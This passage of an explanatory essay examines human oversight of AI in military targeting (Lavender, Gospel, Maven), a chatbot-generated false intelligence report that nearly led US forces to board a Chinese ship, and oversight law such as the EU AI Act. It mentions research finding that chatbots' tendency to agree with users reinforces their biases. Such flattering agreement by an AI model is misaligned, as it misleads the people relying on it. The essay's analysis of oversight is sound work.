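For Gaza, the Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the military's targeting centre. They worked with Lavender and the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other sites as targets. A former chief of staff said that the Gospel produced 100 targets a day in 2021. The military said that the Gospel had helped to bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November 2023, or roughly 450 a day since the war began. For Iran, the table shows how long Central Command's civilian-harm team could have spent on each first-day target if it had reviewed them all.

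| | Recommendations | Reviewers | Time each can spend | Time per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, at the 2021 rate | 100 a day (reported) | 300 (reported) | 8 hours a day (assumed) | 24 hours |
| Gaza, October 2023 | 450 a day (from reported total) | 300 (reported) | 8 hours a day (assumed) | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| The same, if few soldiers review | 450 a day (from reported total) | 30 (assumed) | 8 hours a day (assumed) | 32 minutes |
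| The same, for military lawyers | 450 a day (from reported total) | 3 (assumed) | 8 hours a day (assumed) | 3 minutes |
| Iran, civilian-harm team before the cuts | 1,000 (reported) | 10 (reported) | 14 days of 12 hours (assumed) | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| Iran, civilian-harm team after the cuts | 1,000 (reported) | 1 (reported) | 14 days of 12 hours (assumed) | 10 minutes |

The figures for Gaza are upper limits, because the 12,000 targets include only those the military bombed, and analysts must also have reviewed some they rejected. The results depend heavily on who has to approve each target. If a lawyer must approve every target and there are only three lawyers, they can spend at most about three minutes on each target, even with 297 other people working on them.

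The number of targets does not by itself explain the 20-second approvals. An officer who handled 48 targets a day at 20 seconds each would finish in 16 minutes, while an eight-hour day would allow ten minutes for each target. Unless other work, such as locating the targets, filled the rest of the day, the officer had time for longer checks, and the army's rules explain the short ones better than the workload does. The Post's sources said that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, so practice apparently varied widely.

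Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an army that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot blame a lack of time for failing to take the precautions the law of war requires.

### Ordering staff to accept an error rate

An order can lead officers to approve the same wrong recommendations that automation bias would. Suppose that 100 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and the army orders its officers to approve every male target. If five of the 100 are women, the officers catch those five mistakes and approve the other 95. Their over-reliance, the share of wrong recommendations they approve, is 95%, although each officer may have known that one recommendation in ten was wrong and wanted to check further. Neither training them to recognise automation bias nor explaining each recommendation would change this, because they would still have to follow the order.

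The choice of cut-off has a similar effect. Suppose 10,000 people score above 90 and 5% of them, or 500, are not militants. Lowering the cut-off to 70 adds another 20,000 people, of whom 20%, or 4,000, are not militants. The list is now three times as long and contains nine times as many mistakes, although the model and the officers are the same.

If the officers' accounts are accurate, the Israeli military made this kind of decision when it approved the use of Lavender's lists knowing about the 10% error rate. It also reportedly set limits on how many bystanders a strike could kill. Two of +972's sources said the early rules allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for one junior militant. According to Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026), The New York Times found that officers could risk up to 20 civilians in a strike and 500 a day, and that the military dropped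 the daily limit after a few days. The military says its assessments of civilian harm follow the law of war.

The officers' accounts don't compare Lavender's 10% error rate with that of analysts working without it. If those analysts were wrong at least as often, an army could reasonably defend the rate by pointing out that humans also make mistakes. But even at the same error rate, a faster system makes more mistakes. At 10%, an army that attacks 50 targets a year makes five mistakes, while one that attacks 100 a day makes 3,650 a year.

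### When every recommendation is correct

Shereshevsky, who worked on the Israeli experiment, and Yuval Shany of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argue that a targeting system can increase destruction without making any mistakes. The law of war permits but does not require attacks on lawful targets. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than they legally could, partly for moral and practical reasons and partly because they could not find more. A system that finds targets quickly removes that last limit.

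In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts identify 100 lawful targets a year, while an AI system identifies 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If an army attacks every target and each attack kills one civilian, which the law may allow, annual civilian deaths rise from 100 to 18,250. This would happen even if the model were perfectly accurate and the officers perfectly attentive.

The argument is theoretical, but the Post's account of Gaza supports part of it. Two people familiar with the operation said that the military had begun to run out of targets, and that the Gospel supplied enough new ones for the bombing to continue without interruption. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a country in such a bitter conflict would have caused as much destruction without the system. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues the opposite, that finding an enemy's capabilities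 faster shortens the war and reduces casualties. The war on Iran does not support his claim so far. The fighting was still going on in late November, although Cooper had told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, according to sources cited by Axios.

One of Shereshevsky and Shany's proposals is to presume that a strike planned with such a system is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Another is to allow strikes that harm civilians only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value target" would be hard to define, and that stricter limits could encourage the defending side to place more fighters among civilians.

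## A false intelligence report about a Chinese ship

Analysts who use Maven or Lavender know that software made the recommendation, but the commanders who act on it may not. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. On 18 September, CNN revealed that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

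According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four unnamed people, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. One source called the intelligence report "entirely false", but outsiders can't check this because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

### From the manifest to the boarding party

The analyst, who worked at Special Operations Command, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, a detailed summary of CNN's story. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government one. The difference may be small, since a former senior official described the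 government's tools as "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

The chatbot's answer drew on public information and classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications. Ynetnews and Hindustan Times write that the chatbot combined the two, while The Indian Express writes that the analyst gave it both already combined. If the analyst chose the material, they had seen everything the chatbot used and could have checked its conclusion against that. But if the chatbot searched government databases itself, the analyst would first have had to find out which records it used and whether it missed any.

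The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered both the chatbot's role and its mistake. The Indian Express credits the discovery to more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information. Neither it nor Ynetnews explains what prompted the check, so it is unclear whether the check was routine or somebody happened to have doubts.

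### What each reader could see

The report is not public, so some of the following is inference. If officials discovered the use of AI only when they looked more closely, the report probably did not mention it prominently, if at all.

| Reader | Could see | Probably could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The manifest intelligence and the chatbot's answer | How the chatbot had reached its answer |
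| Commanders who received the report | A conclusion in the usual format | That a chatbot had identified the cargo |
| The boarding party and aircrews | Their orders and perhaps the same conclusion | The evidence behind the conclusion |
| Officials who made the late check | The underlying intelligence and the chatbot's role | Why the chatbot had made the mistake |

The analyst knowingly relied on an opaque model and made an error of commission by accepting its answer. The commanders, who relied on the same model unknowingly, apparently thought they were reading a colleague's work, so automation bias does not explain their mistake. A course on the dangers of trusting AI might have helped the analyst, but it would have given the commanders no reason to doubt this report.

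According to Ynetnews, military decision-makers are used to treating the standard report as reliable. This made sense when producing one required a trained analyst, because the format was some evidence that a person had weighed the sources. A language model can put a false finding into the same format as easily as a true one. Rewriting the chatbot's answer as a report also removes the original conversation, which would have shown readers what the analyst asked and whether the chatbot expressed any doubt.

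Suppose that analysts identify suspicious cargo correctly 95% of the time, that unchecked chatbot answers are right 70% of the time, and that a tenth of reports rest on such answers. A commander who knows all this but can't tell the reports apart should expect any one of them to be right with a probability of

$$0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 70\% = 92.5\%$$

If the commander's threshold for boarding a ship is 90%, every report meets it, including those that are wrong 30% of the time. If the commander knew which reports relied on a chatbot, only those would need further checks.

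### What British officials wanted before they acted

Doubts also disappeared from intelligence reports before AI. The Butler Review of 2004 found that key British judgments about Iraq's weapons did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) discuss this finding and examine how to preserve such doubts when part of the intelligence comes from AI. They work with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study with the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the government.

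Between June 2023 and January 2024, the researchers interviewed 30 intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials, individually or in focus groups. They also ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed how they would handle a fictional threat to an election. The intelligence in the exercise included invented but technically plausible results from a machine-learning classifier.

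The officials examined these results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose reasoning nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to determine the cause. They would have used its results to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes decision.

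Only a minority of participants asked for further technical detail, such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model or how it had performed in the past. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others could not take part in some of it. One official knew so little about AI that they "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Another would not have made a policy decision without first hearing from experts about the model. Participants considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room.

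The exercise is weak evidence of how officials behave in a real crisis. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may act differently when they know researchers are watching. The exercise also had no comparison group that received the same intelligence from people. The study excluded operational and tactical decisions. Boarding a ship is at least partly such a decision, though a clash with China would have had strategic consequences.

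More importantly, the officials knew the intelligence came from AI. They were cautious, like the Israeli personnel who approved fewer strikes when they knew a system had supplied the intelligence. The commanders who read about the Chinese ship might have been just as careful if they had known about the chatbot.

### What to disclose, and to whom

Hughes and colleagues recommend disclosing technical information in layers. The report should be clear to a reader with no technical background, and a technical annex on the model's performance and limits should be available on request. Experts should offer short, optional briefings before high-stakes meetings where an important judgment depends on AI. The researchers also call for basic training for decision-makers and a formal accreditation scheme for the AI systems that analysts use.

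They don't think every use of AI needs a label. If AI only helped to confirm a source, mentioning it could distract readers or lead them to give the tool's output too much weight. The AI's role matters much more if the judgment couldn't be supported without its output. Participants generally agreed that in most cases the final report needed to say only that AI had been used.

Such a statement in the report on the Chinese ship would have been a start, but it could have misled readers. The analyst used AI both to identify the cargo and to format the report. A commander who read "prepared with the help of AI" might have assumed that AI was used only for the formatting. If most reports carried the same sentence, readers would soon learn to ignore it. A useful warning would have specified that the identification of the cargo came from a chatbot and that nobody had confirmed it.

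Hughes and colleagues also propose a way to simplify technical uncertainty as it passes up the chain. The analyst starts with measures such as the model's error rates and information about its training data, and reduces them to the model's accuracy and past consistency. The analyst then combines these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which helps determine the wording of the final report.

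British analysts already use standard wording for this. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), which sets standards for the country's intelligence analysts, defines "highly likely" as a probability of roughly 80% to 90% in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). Analysts separately rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on how sound the basis for that probability is. An analyst could therefore judge it highly likely that a ship carries weapons parts but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on a single source.

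This works best for a model that does the same task repeatedly, such as a classifier with a known error rate. A general chatbot asked an unusual question about a manifest may have no track record on similar questions. The analyst would have to guess how reliable the answer was, and would report that guess to the commander in the same few words used for a measured error rate.

The proposal also makes the analyst responsible for evaluating the AI and explaining its limits, but in the case of the ship, the analyst had accepted the wrong answer. An analyst who sees no reason to doubt a chatbot wouldn't warn a commander about it, so somebody else would have to check the evidence independently.

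Hughes and colleagues warn that confirming AI results by hand could cancel out the time AI saves. They also think avoiding AI would be risky, because analysts have far more data than they can read and could miss a real threat. A compromise would be to reserve the slowest checks for reports that could lead to the use of force.

### Why an analyst might not check the answer

Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly. They thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny. This is only their impression, but the less experienced radiologists and pathologists in the medical experiments were also easier to mislead.

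Defense One (2026) describes a similar pattern among chatbot users. In a January study, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the answers or using their own judgment. They relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". If analysts do the same, teaching them to recognise mistakes would not be enough, because some would still pass on mistakes they had recognised.

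Defense One also mentions a February paper from Princeton that found that chatbots' tendency to agree with their users gives people false confidence and reinforces their existing biases. An analyst who already suspected the ship might therefore have received more support for that suspicion than the evidence justified. Nothing published about the incident shows what the analyst suspected or how they worded the question.

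### Whether the chatbot's reasoning would have helped

The analyst could have attached the chatbot's written reasoning to the report. This would have revealed that a chatbot was involved, but might also have made the wrong conclusion more convincing. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested how people respond to such reasoning when they know something important that the AI does not.

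They asked 752 online participants to predict which job candidates a company would hire. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula determined the right answer. Each extra point multiplied the odds of being hired by about 2.7 for education, 3.3 for experience and 4.5 for personality fit. Participants had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. They gave their own answer, saw a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and then gave a final answer. The first and final answers each earned 7.5 cents if correct.

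For the first 20 candidates, neither the participants nor the AI had the rating for personality fit. For the next 20, the participants had it but the AI still did not, and the researchers told the participants this. One group saw only the AI's recommendations. A second group also saw one line of reasoning for each recommendation, and a third saw three, all leading to the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
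|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the extra rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating, so they understood that it mattered. But those who saw the AI's reasoning still agreed with it about four percentage points more often than those who did not, and the extra rating helped them less. Long and short reasoning had similar effects.

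The effect is modest, at less than one extra agreement per person over 20 candidates. The gain in accuracy may also be smaller partly because accuracy was higher to begin with. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy when people and the AI had the same information, because the AI was then more accurate than the people. The participants were paid little to judge fictitious candidates, and the researchers note that experts could be harder or easier to influence.

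The experiment still suggests a problem for a commander who knows something the chatbot does not. A naval officer might know that the ship regularly delivers similar machinery to a civilian factory, but give this knowledge too little weight after reading a fluent argument that the machinery is for nuclear weapons. The written reasoning might also leave out what produced the answer, as earlier experiments showed.

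The original manifest entry might be more useful than the chatbot's reasoning. A specialist could check the claim about weapons parts against the cargo description, much as people in the maze experiment could see the AI's suggested route go through a wall. This would work only if the entry was specific enough to reveal the mistake and someone with the right knowledge read it.

### What has changed since

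The British government promised to "carefully consider" the findings when CETaS published its study in April 2024 (UK government, *AI will be key to future national security decision making*). PHIA published new guidance in March 2025, but neither its explanation of uncertainty nor its analytical standards (PHIA, 2025) mentions AI. Individual organisations can add to the standards, and intelligence agencies do not publish all their rules, so some of CETaS's recommendations may be in use without any public announcement.

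The standards tell analysts to keep a fully referenced version of each report and to record their methods. Analysts may mention those methods in the report that decision-makers receive, but they don't have to. If British analysts followed only these standards in a similar case, the minister deciding whether to board the ship might never learn of the chatbot's role, although an auditor could discover it afterwards.

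US officials told CNN that no single set of rules governed how to verify AI-generated information before using it in operations, even though the Pentagon was rapidly giving its staff access to AI tools. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten projects were weapons and tools for tasks such as identifying targets, so the findings may not apply to chatbots that help write intelligence reports. Three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The office that helps teach staff about responsible AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

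After CNN's story, the Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for independent investigations into the ship incident and the strike on the school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their letter, in which they call for standards strong enough to keep AI-generated errors out of every intelligence report that agencies distribute. No standard can guarantee this, just as none has kept out human errors. A more realistic rule would require analysts to mark any judgment that depends on an unconfirmed AI answer. Software could make this rule easier to enforce by automatically attaching the original AI conversation to the report, so that the warning wouldn't depend on the analyst remembering to include it.

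## Laws that require a human who understands the system

American officials had no single set of rules for checking AI-generated intelligence when the report on the Chinese ship went out. The European Union has detailed rules on human oversight for civilian uses of AI. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires makers to design every high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

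The Act lists high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring, border control and some police and court work. AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices, is also high-risk. A network that detects pneumonia in X-rays would normally count, as would software that helps police estimate whether a suspect will reoffend. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could use a system like Lavender without meeting the Act's requirements.

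The oversight rules do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What Article 14 requires

The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider (the company that develops the system) either to build in oversight measures or to identify measures for the deployer (the hospital, bank or agency that uses the system) to put in place. The provider must also supply the system in a form that lets the overseer do five things.

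The overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and notice when it behaves abnormally. A radiologist might need to know, for example, that a network misses more cases in images from one type of scanner. Article 13 of the EU AI Act therefore requires instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. But a provider can report only what it has tested. If nobody had tested the X-ray network that recognised hospitals on images from Indiana, its instructions could truthfully have given an AUC of 0.931.

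The Act explicitly names automation bias and requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of it, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a decision. Awareness is weak protection, since research has found that training and instructions do not prevent the bias. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning on the screen. Article 14 does not mention the opposite error, rejecting good advice.

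Under Article 14, the overseer should be able to interpret the system's output correctly with the help of, for example, the "interpretation tools and methods available". For a pneumonia score of 87%, this might only mean knowing how often patients with that score have pneumonia, or it might mean knowing what in the X-ray produced the score, which nobody can reliably find out for many networks. The word "available" favours the weaker reading, because providers cannot supply tools that do not exist. Article 14 does not ban opaque models or set a standard of accuracy for the heatmaps or written explanations that come with them.

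The overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system, in any particular situation.

The overseer must have a button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. An inspector can easily check that the button works, but it is of little use to an overseer who can't tell when to press it.

The provider has to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes.

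The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9%, but the figure stays near 30% if the same lookalikes fool both. EU or national law can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if legislators consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those fields could lead to an arrest.

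### What the person affected can find out

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision about them is based on one of the listed high-risk systems. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

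A related right to an explanation already applies under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, and the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

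An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the agency should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

The EU judges instead held that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

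A company can produce that kind of explanation even for an opaque model. Suppose a lender requires 60 points and the model gives an applicant 57. The lender reruns the model, changing one detail each time, and finds that she would score 61 with two more years at her current address and 64 with a different postcode. Both findings are true of the model, and the lender didn't have to read its weights to get them. But if the lender tells her only about the address history, she won't learn that the model penalises her neighbourhood, which might be her best ground for a complaint. Neither finding shows whether the model predicts well.

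Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The judges ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. They also ruled that an Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with EU law. In the Loomis case, by contrast, the Wisconsin court let the COMPAS formula stay secret.

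The privacy law covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company might hope to avoid it by having an employee approve each score. The same EU court had partly closed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court ruled that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it.

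### American military rules

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard falls far short of the "meaningful human control" that campaigners want, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Like Article 14, the directive addresses understanding, in this case by requiring weapon interfaces that trained operators can easily understand. But it governs weapon systems, so it does little to regulate software such as Maven that recommends targets and leaves the attack to people.

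The directive's wording may already have changed. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which could radically change the American approach to AI in war, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. The memorandum also makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for the use of AI, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out.

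The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV reports that the new text envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people now initiate them. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. Having people monitor actions instead of initiating them would make some mistakes harder to prevent, because an attack could go ahead without anyone deciding to launch it, as happened when the Patriot hit the F-18. A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval might not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

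The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of countries have endorsed it. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision support as well as weapons, but it is not legally binding, and it is unclear whether the current US government still treats it as policy.

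The Pentagon's priority is speed. In a January 2026 memo, it said it would become an "AI-first" force, according to KJZZ, and the June memorandum had a similar aim. The Pentagon also still has an older policy on responsible AI, a set of six principles in a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the Government Accountability Office's October 2026 review, told KJZZ that the 2021 memo was not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials her team surveyed said their projects' requirements did not match the principles.

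The Pentagon has also struggled to carry out its own plan for responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 tasks were incomplete in April 2026, and that the council coordinating the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended a formal charter for the council and action on the staff shortage. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports their warning that both problems could slow the adoption of AI. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations, though its officials had said they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts.

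### The case against oversight rules

Keating (2026) suggests in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that people who call for a human in the loop are probably imagining someone like Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false and did not pass it on.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies. He argued that they assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that research has not found this ability in most people. The experiments with doctors and with pictures of aircraft mostly support him, although some groups, such as the West Point cadets, resisted bad advice fairly well.

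Green also argued that oversight rules can make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly rejects 100 valid claims and a reviewer catches 20 of the mistakes. Eighty people still lose money they are owed, but an official has now signed each refusal. The agency can tell the public that a person decides every case, and can blame the reviewer when a mistake is discovered. Without the reviewer, legislators might have refused to allow the software because of the 100 mistakes. A critic quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* similarly complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

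Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its staff can oversee the algorithm as proposed. The public would then have a chance to review the plan, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

One reply is that a legal duty to oversee gives the overseer training and authority that an employer might otherwise refuse. *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a compliance guide, notes that Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to appoint people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that gave its radiologists no training in a new system, or punished them for overriding it, would break the law. Article 26 does not list time, but a radiologist could argue that nobody can effectively oversee a system in 20 seconds per scan. If an agency could legally remove the reviewer, it might do so to save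 money, and then nobody would catch even the 20 mistakes.

This reply works best where the employer is the obstacle. The officers who described approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds might have caught more mistakes if they had been entitled to refuse, though the Act would not have covered them. The reply is weaker where people have time and authority but can't tell good advice from bad, as with the medical students in Wuhan. Requiring evidence before adoption, as Green demands, would help them more, and a legislature could do that while keeping the duty to oversee.

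### How a regulator could test oversight

The rate of overrides is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose that three overseers each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 100 are wrong:

| Overseer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0% | 0 |
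| Overrides at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% | −80 |
| Catches most mistakes | 70 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 11.5% | +25 |

The skilled overseer improves decisions and the random one makes them worse, even though they override recommendations at almost the same rate. A regulator therefore needs to know how often overseers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

Planting cases with known answers would measure both. Airport software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could similarly mix old scans with confirmed diagnoses into a radiologist's normal work, attach wrong recommendations to some, and remove the scans before they affected a patient. If the radiologist caught 60% of 50 wrong recommendations, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a careful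 overseer from one who approves nearly everything. The planted mistakes would have to resemble the system's real ones, including those caused by shortcuts, or the test could overstate how well people catch real mistakes.

A regulator could also have the deployer withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases, as the researchers did in Dane County. If either the staff or the system makes better decisions alone than the two do together, the current arrangement needs to change.

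Some failures of oversight would show up in ordinary records. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the log shows an overseer approving a recommendation every 20 seconds, the overseer is not checking properly. An inspector could also compare how much work it takes to approve a recommendation and to override it. If approval takes one click and an override requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature, staff under pressure will tend to approve. The inspector should also find out how often supervisors reverse overrides and what happens afterwards to the staff who made them.
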